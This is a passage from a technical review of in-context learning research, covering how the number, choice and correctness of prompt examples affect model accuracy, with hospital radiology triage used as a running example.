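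Varied tasks also help outside linear regression. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Of the five numbers of training tasks they tried, from 32 to 512, only 256 and 512 led to high accuracy on new tasks. New tasks with new inputs were even harder. The model's epistemic uncertainty, measured as disagreement between plausible versions of its weights, fell sharply at the point where accuracy on new tasks rose. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), more varied tasks also narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks. A learner with fixed internal features did somewhat worse on the familiar tasks as a result, while one that could learn its features mainly did better on the new ones.

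### A learned procedure or recall

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that a model does both in proportions that change during training. In their account, its prediction is a weighted average,

prediction = *s* × recall predictor + (1 − *s*) × general predictor

and the weight *s* follows from

log [*s* / (1 − *s*)] = *γN*^(1−*α*) Δ*L* − Δ*K*

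*N* is the amount of training, and Δ*L* is how much better recall does on the training tasks. Δ*K* is a penalty for the extra complexity of recall, which has to store every task. The constants *γ* and *α*, and a third inside the penalty, are fitted to trained models. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the model generalises. As *N* grows, the advantage of recall outweighs the penalty, and the model can lose its ability to generalise. More tasks increase the penalty and reduce the advantage, which delays the switch to recall. Wider networks behave as if the penalty were smaller, so they recall more.

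With only three constants, the formula closely fitted the behaviour of trained transformers on linear regression, a classification task and a task of estimating the contents of urns. Raventós and colleagues reported that, above the threshold, further training only brings a model closer to the general predictor. But Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards recall even with many tasks, at least in the urn task, so exceeding the threshold may only delay the shift to recall for a very long time.

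*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. Its tasks are Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends on the ones before. With more than about 256 chains, the model could memorise only some of them, and the trend suggests that it would memorise none above about 5,000. The 5,000 figure is an extrapolation, so the disagreement is unresolved.

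The training error doesn't show whether a model is getting better at new tasks, so a developer has to test it on tasks kept out of training. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training error fell steadily whatever the number of training tasks, but the error on new tasks rose when there were few training tasks and fell when there were many.

Even a model that generalises does not seem to run a textbook method. With more than enough examples, the transformers of Hill and colleagues still had errors several orders of magnitude larger than those of least squares, even on familiar inputs. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the squared error levels off at about 0.00001, nine orders of magnitude worse than simple iterative methods achieve. An error that small would rarely matter for sorting reports, but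 it suggests that the model is not running one of those methods. The best current description is that the model has learned an approximation that holds near the training data. Why the approximation works so well there is less clear. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) concludes that the theory is unsettled even for the simple functions on which in-context learning succeeds.

### Noisy labels and network size

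Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, added errors to the labels in the prompt. For a model trained on clean labels, Gaussian noise made little difference up to a standard deviation of about 0.45, around a tenth of the labels' own standard deviation of about 4.5. The model tolerated only about half as much noise when the errors came as occasional spikes. Errors proportional to the label made little difference up to about 23% of the label's size. With spikes or proportional errors, the model could do worse than always answering zero.

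When there are 20 weights to estimate and about 20 noisy examples, least squares fits the noise exactly and makes large errors. Cheng and colleagues report that their transformer kept improving as the number of examples passed through this range. Garg and colleagues' model had the same design, but its error peaked there, as it does for least squares, so this advantage may not be dependable.

Training with noise made models more robust to heavy noise in the prompt. Networks with six or 12 layers still performed almost as well on clean prompts, but a network with three layers became clearly worse on them. A small model may therefore have to give up accuracy on clean examples to tolerate noisy ones.

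Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, object that the 2024 comparison favoured the transformer. It used squared error, which the transformer had been trained to minimise, and compared the transformer with least squares, which is not the best method for noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. Their own transformers still equalled or beat classical methods better suited to the noise. When the noise included extreme outliers, only the transformer and one robust classical method improved with more examples.

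This result is compatible with the failures under shifted inputs because, in the tests with unusual inputs, Cao and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same distribution. The "uncertainty" in their title refers to departures from textbook assumptions, not from the training distribution. Some of the transformer's advantage may also come from prior knowledge. It did best when all the task weights were positive, which it could learn in training and the classical methods did not use.

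### From small transformers to language models

These experiments can show that a mechanism is possible, and they give exact errors for the models tested. Showing that language models use the same mechanism takes separate evidence. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. The models could continue patterns made of random tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorised. They did worse when the tokens were rare, which should make no difference to a general procedure for copying patterns. As in the small transformers, the ability goes beyond recall but still depends on the training data.

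Earlier work had linked in-context learning to parts of the network that find a repeated token and copy what followed it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added copying exercises to the training text of language models with up to one billion parameters. The copying parts became more active, but performance with examples in the prompt did not reliably improve. On a set of simple tasks such as capitalising words, the largest model did best when trained without the exercises.

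The numbers transfer even less well to language models. Nobody has an agreed way to divide web text into tasks and count them, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, so a hospital cannot find out whether a language model is above or below a threshold for radiology. Nor can an error of 0.0006 on invented sums be used to predict how many haemorrhages a model will label "not urgent", which requires measurements of language models on real tasks.

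## How accuracy changes with the number of examples and the size of the model

Language models sometimes do much worse when a prompt gains another correct example of the right task, whereas an ideal Bayesian predictor would do no worse on average. As examples are added, a language model's measured accuracy can rise, level off, collapse, or fall from the first example onwards, and the size of the model doesn't reliably predict which of these will happen.

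### From zero to eight examples

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five language models sort 200 news articles into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Each model sorted the same articles six times, with between zero and eight examples in the prompt. The scores below are macro F1. A category's F1 combines recall (the share of its articles that the model labels correctly) and precision (the share of articles given its label that belong to it). Macro F1 is the unweighted average across categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

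| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
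| Llama 3.3 70B, scored with faulty software | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |

Dwivedi and Soni describe four patterns. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini do well without examples and slightly better with them, but the gain could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B does badly without examples, improves with one, and does badly again with eight. Llama 4 Scout does best without examples and worse with any number of them, though the size of the drop varies erratically. Llama 3.3 70B also does best without examples, drops to its lowest score with two, and then recovers about half of the loss.

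Dwivedi and Soni describe four patterns from only five models, so a sixth model would probably fit none of them. The scheme meant to explain the patterns doesn't quite fit the five models either. It classes Scout as having a weak initial grasp of the task and GPT-4o-mini as having a strong one, but Scout scored higher without examples. Eight short news items fill only a tiny part of the 8B model's input window, so the paper's suggestion that eight examples overwhelmed the model's context capacity is hard to believe.

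The choice of examples may matter more than their number here. A prompt with one, two or three examples cannot show all four categories, and a model might give the missing ones a low probability. This would fit the 70B model, which recovers once there are enough examples to cover every category, but not Scout, which did as badly with eight examples as with one.

The experiment cannot settle this, because it used only one set of examples for each number of examples and always grouped them by category. The 70B model's score fell from a 95% interval of 0.864 to 0.945 without examples to one of 0.574 to 0.694 with two. That drop is far too large to be explained by which 200 articles happened to be in the test. But the intervals don't account for the choice of examples in the prompt, and a different two might have given quite a different score.

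### When software misreads the answer

The last row of the table comes from the same 70B model. The model replies in text, so a separate program has to find the category in each reply. When the prompt contained five examples, Dwivedi and Soni's first program found no category in 76% of the replies, and the model scored 0.256. A corrected program reduced that share to 2%, and the score rose to 0.785. The measurement error was therefore about twice the biggest real drop in the table.

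Dwivedi and Soni's explanation for the original fault, that long replies put the category inside a sentence, is probably incomplete. The first program, as printed, looks for a category name anywhere in the reply, so it would have found "World" in the sentence they quote as a failure. That sentence is also longer than the 20-token limit they set for each reply. The correction clearly changed the scores, but the cause of the original fault remains unclear.

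The corrected program can still misread replies, so part of the remaining decline could be a reading error. It takes the first category name it finds, with or without a capital letter, so it would count a reply that began "This article about a world record in swimming" as "World". Dwivedi and Soni treat the near-absence of unreadable replies as confirmation that the remaining decline is real misclassification, but the program can find a category name in a reply and still record the wrong category.

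The same fault could easily occur in a hospital. A program that searches replies for the word "urgent" will also find it in "not urgent", so it could mark every report urgent without flagging any reply as unreadable. Staff can catch this by comparing a few dozen raw replies with the recorded labels. They should repeat the check at each number of examples, because the wording of replies can change with the prompt.

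### Longer prompts

*Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification* (Dil, Arodz and McInnes, 2026) tested prompts with up to 60 examples. The main model, Qwen3 14B, read passages about gut bacteria and mental health and chose the relation between two marked terms in each passage from a fixed list, which included "located in" and "influence". For each query, software picked the most similar passages from a labelled archive as examples. The table gives the results on 20,227 cases when the model did not use step-by-step reasoning.

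| Examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.105 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.799 | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Answers not on the list | 39 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 16 |

The score rises steeply up to ten examples and levels off somewhere between 25 and 40. Dil and colleagues don't claim an exact point, because they tested most example counts only once, and scores from repeated runs with the same count had a standard deviation of 0.020 to 0.031. The limited input window may partly explain the plateau. They set it to 8,000 tokens and allowed passages of up to 200 tokens, so 60 passages of the maximum length would not have fitted.

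This task is also unusually easy to solve from examples. The marked terms come with their types, such as a bacterium or a disease, and 42 of the 45 pairs of types allow only one relation. For those pairs, a single example with the same types reveals the answer, and adding examples makes such a match more likely. The curve could have this shape even if the model made little use of the passages' meaning.

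Another of the team's datasets removes the shortcut, because both terms are always drugs. The same model scored 0.351 on it without examples, 0.546 with ten and 0.548 with 25. This plateau is much lower, but a small model fine-tuned on the archive reached 0.842, so ambiguity in the remaining cases doesn't explain it. Dil and colleagues suggest that a few examples cannot convey the conventions of the annotation guideline that defines this dataset's categories. The same limit may apply to a hospital's definition of "urgent", which is also largely a convention.

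Whether examples help can also depend on the measure. On the BioRED dataset, ten examples raised Qwen3's macro F1 from 0.349 to 0.383 but lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 41.9%. More than half of BioRED's cases belong to one category, and the model got better at rare categories while getting worse overall. The average score can also level off while the model still does poorly on one category. On the gut dataset, with 25 examples, F1 was 0.996 for "used by" but only 0.576 for "change abundance".

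*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on mathematics problems, varying the number of solved problems in the prompt. As examples were added, the accuracy of all four models rose, peaked and then fell. The study also tested two models built for very long inputs, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on up to 1,300 examples. Their accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900. Relative to its own accuracy without examples, the larger model did better than the smaller one throughout.

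The two studies are consistent. A passage about the same kinds of terms can determine the answer to a classification query, but the solution to one mathematics problem seldom contains the solution to another. Once the first few solved problems have shown what a good answer looks like, more of them may add little to offset any harm the longer prompt does to accuracy.

### Whether larger models gain more

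A weak model has more room to improve, but it may lack the capacity to make use of examples. These opposing effects may explain why the measurements conflict.

The effect of model size is clearest within one family of models. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes play six games against a fixed opponent, with or without records of up to three earlier games in the prompt. The records generally hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose share of wins fell from 0.30 to 0.11 in checkers and from 0.45 to 0.20 in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The 32-billion-parameter model's share in Stratego rose from 0.6 to 0.8. The individual figures are rough because each setting had only 20 matches. Each model also saw records of its own games, so the small model may have done worse partly because it was learning from worse play.

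Dil and colleagues compared three models from different families. On the gut dataset, the larger models gained more from ten examples. Macro F1 rose by 0.207 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.290 for one with 12 billion and 0.662 for Qwen3 with 14 billion. On drug interactions, however, the smallest model gained the most. In the news experiment, the 8B model performed much better with one example, while the 70B model performed worse.

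Models of about the same size can differ just as much. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models of about 8 billion parameters, first with a plain request to reason step by step and then with three correct worked solutions in the prompt. Each figure is an average score over five runs.

| Task | Qwen3 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
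| Finding items in a text (MiddleMatch) | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| Multi-step work with apps (AppWorld) | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

The scores rose in seven of the 15 cases and fell in the other eight. In mathematics, the examples raised the weakest model's score by ten points and lowered the strongest model's by 19. A hospital that read only the Gemma results would add worked solutions to its prompt, and it could lose a lot of accuracy if it then used Ministral.

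### Why extra examples can lower accuracy

Several things change at once when someone adds examples to a prompt, and most studies don't separate them.

Input length is the simplest explanation for the drop in accuracy with very many examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that so many examples may exceed what the model can attend to, but they also mention interference between examples, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two. A hospital could test this by replacing the extra examples with the same amount of neutral text. If accuracy falls just as far, length is the cause.

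If accuracy doesn't drop with neutral text, the content of the examples is a more likely cause. A model may copy details from an example that are irrelevant to the query. This could explain the small model's losses at games, since a record of an earlier game contains many moves that don't apply to the current one. Dwivedi and Soni similarly propose, but did not test, that the examples lead the 70B model to reason about them instead of just naming a category.

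Adding examples can raise or lower scores by changing how often a model makes format errors. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose by 0.34 with one example, probably because the example showed it how to reply. In the gut dataset, however, answers outside the list can explain almost none of the change in score, because even without examples there were only 39 in more than 20,000. Examples may also set a pattern that conflicts with the query's instructions. This would fit the results of Zhang and colleagues' test, in which all three models got slightly worse at following precise instructions.

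When software picks the examples most similar to the query, each added example is a weaker match than the ones before it. If accuracy falls as examples are added, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the number of examples or their poorer match. Comparing accuracy with 20 close matches and with 20 random reports would show how much similarity matters when the number is fixed.

The order of the examples also affects accuracy, as it did in the small models of Xie and colleagues. Dwivedi and Soni cite earlier work that found order effects of up to 30% in language models. Their own prompts grouped examples by category, so the last examples before the query always came from the same category. Testing the same examples in several shuffled orders is an easy way to measure this effect. Mislabelled examples can also lower accuracy, but none of these experiments added them deliberately.

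### Material that was absent from training

News, mathematics and biomedical abstracts resemble text on which language models have trained. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on material that is mostly new to them. Its 1,899 tasks are based on 500 documents or datasets, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an invented drone system. Dou and colleagues distinguish learning from such material from learning a task through labelled examples, but it is close to what a model must do when a hospital pastes its own protocol into a prompt.

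Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Models did worst, at about 12%, on the tasks closest to learning from examples, in which they have to work out rules from data or simulate a system.

More recent models have done only slightly better. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, reports September scores of 27.6% for Hy4-preview, 27.0% for Kimi K3 and 23.9% for Qwen3.8, which has more than a trillion parameters. The list has no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the strongest models may well do better. The team also trained a model with 35 billion parameters on about 10,000 exercises in using documents, which raised its score from 13.7% to 24.6%. This is slightly above Qwen3.8's score, so the training made up for a very large difference in size, at least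 on this test.

These percentages understate how much the models get right, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, which number 16.6 on average. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran four recent models on CL-bench Life, a sister test that uses chats, logs and personal records. The models solved only 14.6% of the tasks but met roughly 70% of the criteria. For a hospital, though, the strict score may be more relevant, since an answer that gets everything right except a safety rule is still dangerous.

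The models seldom lacked the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined in CL-bench to the task or the document. Dou and colleagues found that, for each model, more than half of the failed answers ignored something in the document, a similar or larger share misapplied something, and at least a third broke a formatting rule (one answer can do all three).

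For example, in a task from Qi and colleagues, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asks which moves would have been better, and all four models answer in chess notation. Qi and colleagues then had the models list the user's requirements before answering and check the answer afterwards, which raised the average share of solved tasks from 14.6% to 21.0%. In a triage prompt, a model could similarly overlook a rule such as "a misplaced tube is always urgent" if the rule appears far above the report.

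Scores on CL-bench also fell as inputs got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Long documents may come with harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

### Memorised test data

A model can also score well because it has already memorized the material being tested. The AllSpark Team asked a model about a famous technical standard without showing it the text, and it got full marks. When the team changed the names and numbers in the standard, the model scored almost zero. In an ordinary test that included the original document, the high score would have been mistaken for evidence that the model had used the document.

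The team therefore kept a question only if the model met at least 60% of the criteria with the document, at most 30% without it, and at least 40 points more with it than without. About a third of the questions failed at the first attempt, even though the documents had already been altered.

The news articles in Dwivedi and Soni's experiment come from a public 2015 dataset, so the models may have trained on some of them, along with their labels. This could inflate the scores models get without examples and make examples look less useful than they would be on new material. Examples from the same dataset might also help a model recall it, which would make examples look more useful. The experiment has no check for either effect.

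Private reports are less likely to have been in a model's training data, but a hospital can create a similar problem by splitting one patient's reports between the archive and the test. A radiologist may copy much of an earlier report into a follow-up. If the earlier report is in the archive and the follow-up is in the test, the software will pick the earlier one as an example, and the model can copy its label. Dil and colleagues checked that no article appeared in both their archive and their test. A hospital should also keep all of a patient's reports together, either in the archive or in the test.

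### Choosing the number by measurement

Since neither the size of the model nor its accuracy without examples predicts the best number of examples, the hospital has to try several numbers on its own reports. Zero should be one of them, because two of the five models in the news experiment did best without examples. The hospital should test every number on the same reports, using several random sets of examples in several orders. If accuracy differs as much between two sets of eight examples as it does between four examples and eight, the choice of examples matters more than the choice between four and eight.

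The number of labelled reports limits what such a test can detect. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that they would have needed at least 700 articles to detect a difference of 0.04 reliably. For the hospital, the number of urgent reports matters most. If 13% of reports are urgent, a test on 200 contains about 26 urgent ones, and one more miss raises the miss rate by almost four percentage points. It makes sense to add more urgent reports to the test and calculate the miss rate and false-alarm rate separately.

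Choosing the number of examples with the highest measured accuracy also tends to overstate that accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 90% for each of six numbers of examples, and each is tested on 200 reports, with errors independent of the others'. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the highest of the six will be nearly 93% on average. Testing all six on the same reports reduces this bias, because their errors overlap, but doesn't eliminate it. The hospital should therefore test the chosen prompt again on reports that weren't used to choose it, and estimate its error rate from that second test alone.

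When several numbers of examples work about equally well, the smallest is usually the best choice, since every example makes each request longer and more expensive. The result holds only for that model, prompt and way of picking examples, so a new version of the model calls for a new test. The test is cheap to run. Dwivedi and Soni list costs of two and eight cents for the two paid models in their experiment, and most of the expense is in having radiologists label the reports.

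## What happens when the examples are wrong

Some of the radiologists' labels will be wrong. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, 26% of prompts with six examples will contain at least one mistake. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), some small transformers still classified new cases correctly when 40% of the example labels were flipped. Language models are harder to predict because they have already learned what words like "urgent" mean. They can answer from that knowledge, from the examples or from both, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much each contributes.

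### Whether the labels matter

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) started the dispute in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct labels in prompts with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. For nearly all the models, random labels lowered the score by no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Even when every label was wrong, models did better than with no examples, although one model, GPT-J, lost nearly ten points on classification.

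Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated text lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which answers are possible, what the inputs look like and how to format a reply.

Two features of the experiment make labels look less important than they are. In a two-label task, half of random labels are right by chance. Several of the models were also hardly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

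In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels for each of 17 classification datasets, and called its slope the *sensitivity*. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels that became wrong. Sensitivity was slightly below zero on some datasets and 0.815 on one about hate speech. If two of the hospital's six examples were mislabelled, the predicted loss would be about 10 points at the average slope and 27 at the steepest.

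Sensitivity was lowest on tasks that the models could barely do. Some of the high values came from datasets where one label is much more common, because flipping labels also changes which label the model sees most often. When the team balanced the examples in four such datasets, average sensitivity was still 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for another. More examples increased sensitivity, while a more detailed task description in the prompt reduced it. A hospital that defines "urgent" in its prompt may therefore get some protection from mislabelled examples.

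### Why larger models can be more affected

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) flipped up to 100% of the labels in 32-example prompts for six two-label tasks, then scored the answers against the true labels. When every label is flipped, a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows them perfectly drops to 100% minus that accuracy, for example from 90% to 10%.

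When the labels in the examples were wrong, the accuracy of small models changed little and seldom fell below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and that of the largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, fell to 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override what they already know about the labels.

Training also affects whether a model follows flipped labels. With flipped labels, the original GPT-3's accuracy never fell clearly below 50%, despite its 175 billion parameters. Neither did the accuracy of any version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

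Following flipped labels is harmful if the labels are mistakes, but useful if they express a local rule. Suppose the hospital treats a misplaced tube as urgent and the model's training suggests otherwise. A model that keeps to its training will hardly be affected by a mislabelled report, but it will also fail to learn the hospital's rule from correctly labelled ones. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples could show what they meant, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones and gained more from extra examples. Larger models can therefore benefit more from good examples and be harmed more by bad ones.

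Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation. They analyse a transformer with one layer of simplified attention on linear tasks, and measure its size by *r*, the number of features of the input that it can use. Training makes it use the features that vary most. After long training prompts, its average squared error is approximately

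error ≈ *U* + [(*r* + 1)*K* + *rU* + *rσ*²] / *M*

Here *K* is the part of the true signal carried by the features that the model uses, *U* is the part carried by the other features, *M* is the number of examples and *σ*² is the variance of the label noise. A larger model uses more features, which reduces *U*, but each extra feature is another way for noise to affect the answer, so the term *rσ*² grows.

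For example, suppose that a small model uses four features, which carry 80% of the signal, and a large model uses eight, which carry all of it. With 32 examples and a total signal of 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Label noise (*σ*²) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The large model is better with clean labels but worse with noisy ones. Shi and colleagues also flipped labels for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the larger models lost more accuracy. This fits the theory, but language models differ from a single simplified layer in many ways, so other explanations remain possible.

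The formula also assumes that labelling errors are random and independent, so more examples dilute them. But a radiologist who applies an out-of-date rule makes the same mistake every time, so more examples from that radiologist would strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule.

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of labels they could flip before a model's accuracy fell below 70%. With eight examples, the share was 44% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 51% with 1.5 billion and 59% with 3 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion one.

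This measure favours models that start with high accuracy, because they can lose more before reaching 70%. Across the 21 models, the tolerated share correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on clean examples. A model that is still mostly right when 59% of the labels are wrong must also be relying largely on what it learned in training. The figures above 50% are odd, since the paper gives the tested range as 0 to 50%. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, so the study does not test the large models that followed flipped labels in 2023.

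A larger model can lose more accuracy per wrong label than a smaller one and still make fewer errors overall, as long as wrong labels are rare. The hospital should compare models at the error rate it expects in its own labels, perhaps 5%, because accuracy with every label flipped is a poor predictor of accuracy at that rate.

### Overthinking

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside models to see where wrong examples take effect. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and only the last one produces the answer. They also converted the output of each earlier layer into an answer, to see what the model would reply if it stopped there. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, with prompts whose labels were all correct or all wrong.

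Prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones gave similar accuracy up to a certain layer, about layer 14 in GPT-J. After that layer, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones, a decline Halawi and colleagues call *overthinking*. The full GPT-J model was right 65.5% of the time with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. With wrong examples, its first 16 layers alone reached 47.7%.

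Stopping early recovered only about a third of the loss in GPT-J, and less than one percentage point in the larger GPT-NeoX. The early layers are less affected by wrong labels, but they don't reliably hold the right answer.

The team traced part of the effect to attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. Some heads in later layers find earlier examples similar to the query and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and barely affected results with correct examples. A hospital could try this only if it has the model's weights.

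*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found a similar process in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Attention heads in the middle layers store the category of each example's text at the position of its label. Later heads compare the query's category with the stored ones and copy the matching labels. If a label is wrong, they copy it anyway.

A single example whose text doesn't match its label can greatly reduce the odds of the right answer. In a test with six examples, Gao and Gao replaced one example's text with text from the other category but kept its label, which reduced the odds by a factor of about 18. A similar change in Llama-3.2-3B reduced them by only about a fifth.

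Examples can also mislead a model when they all have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight such examples and asked about cases from the other category. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 86% with balanced labels to zero, but a single example with the other label raised it to 42%.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers almost always had the right answer before later layers changed it. But even when the labels were balanced, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 49% in the later layers, so the identical labels explain only part of the decline. The models were not instruction-tuned, and the usual chat format reduced the effect in at least one tuned model.

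The hospital could produce such a prompt without mislabelling any reports. If 13% of its reports are urgent and it picks six at random, 43% of prompts will contain no urgent report. The hospital should therefore include both labels in every prompt.

### Whether the pattern holds in newer models

In the Qwen3 family, a model's preference for flipped labels appears to be related to how strongly certain attention heads suppress the labels' ordinary meaning. Gao and Gao tested four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that the two increased together. They link their results to the work of Wei and colleagues, who had found that only large models followed flipped labels.

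In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly after eight correctly labeled examples and 47.4% after eight with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn reversed labels, which is reasonable because a model that had learned the reversal would score far below 47%. For the hospital, however, a model that is close to guessing is hardly better than one that follows the wrong labels.

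Whether newer models learn flipped labels also depends on more than their size. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with a little over one billion parameters learned them on some tasks. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters did so on some tasks when it reasoned step by step. The same study also tested prompts containing faulty worked solutions. Four or five of them hardly changed accuracy, but 40 reduced it by about half on mathematics problems and questions about dates. A test with only a few examples can therefore miss the harm that the same kind of mistake does in a long prompt.

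Correct examples can also do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary film-review examples with negated ones, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, sometimes below the zero-shot level, and smaller models usually lost more accuracy. So larger models are not more vulnerable to every kind of bad example. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), reasoning models copied steps from a correct worked solution to a question that only resembled the one they were asked.

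These flipped-label tests cover only fairly small models, so they don't show how the strongest models of 2026 respond to wrong labels. In the number-guessing experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, strong models relied too much on examples at the expense of a reliable instruction, unless they reasoned first. If the same is true of labels, a written protocol and time to reason would help a strong model discount a mistaken example, but this needs testing before anyone relies on it.

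### Checking the examples

Two radiologists should label each example independently. If each makes independent mistakes on 5% of reports, only about 0.3% of the labels on which they agree are wrong. The chance that at least one of six examples is mislabeled falls from 26% with one radiologist to 1.6% when both agree on all six. In practice, colleagues make the same mistakes more often than this, because they share training and may share an outdated policy. They will also disagree often, as the rheumatologists in Roberts's study did on half the letters. A third person can settle these disagreements using the written policy. Dropping all the disputed reports would leave only easy examples, which show the model least about how the hospital classifies borderline cases.

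Double labelling is expensive when software picks examples from a large archive. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with ten examples each on a hate-speech task. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 57.5% as the share of wrong labels in the archive rose from zero to half. The team then trained a small model on a clean tenth of the data to correct the labels in each prompt, which raised Llama-2 7B's average accuracy across noise levels from 63.7% to 70.2%.

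Confident learning takes fewer resources. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes it as using a model's probabilities to estimate how often one label is given in place of another. With either method, a hospital should send suspicious labels to a radiologist instead of changing them automatically, because an unusual label may be correct under a local rule.

Each example also needs a record of where the report came from, who labelled it, when, and under which version of the policy. Staff can then find the labels that need review when the policy changes. The record should also show whether a language model proposed the label, because such a label may repeat the assumption that the example is supposed to correct.

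Provenance also helps against deliberate tampering, the worst case of label error. Someone who tampers with an archive can choose the most damaging mistakes, so tests with random errors understate the possible harm. The hospital should limit who can change the archive, log every change and be able to restore an earlier version.

Finally, staff can measure what each example contributes by leaving it out. Qiu and colleagues define an example's usefulness as

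usefulness = error rate without the example − error rate with it

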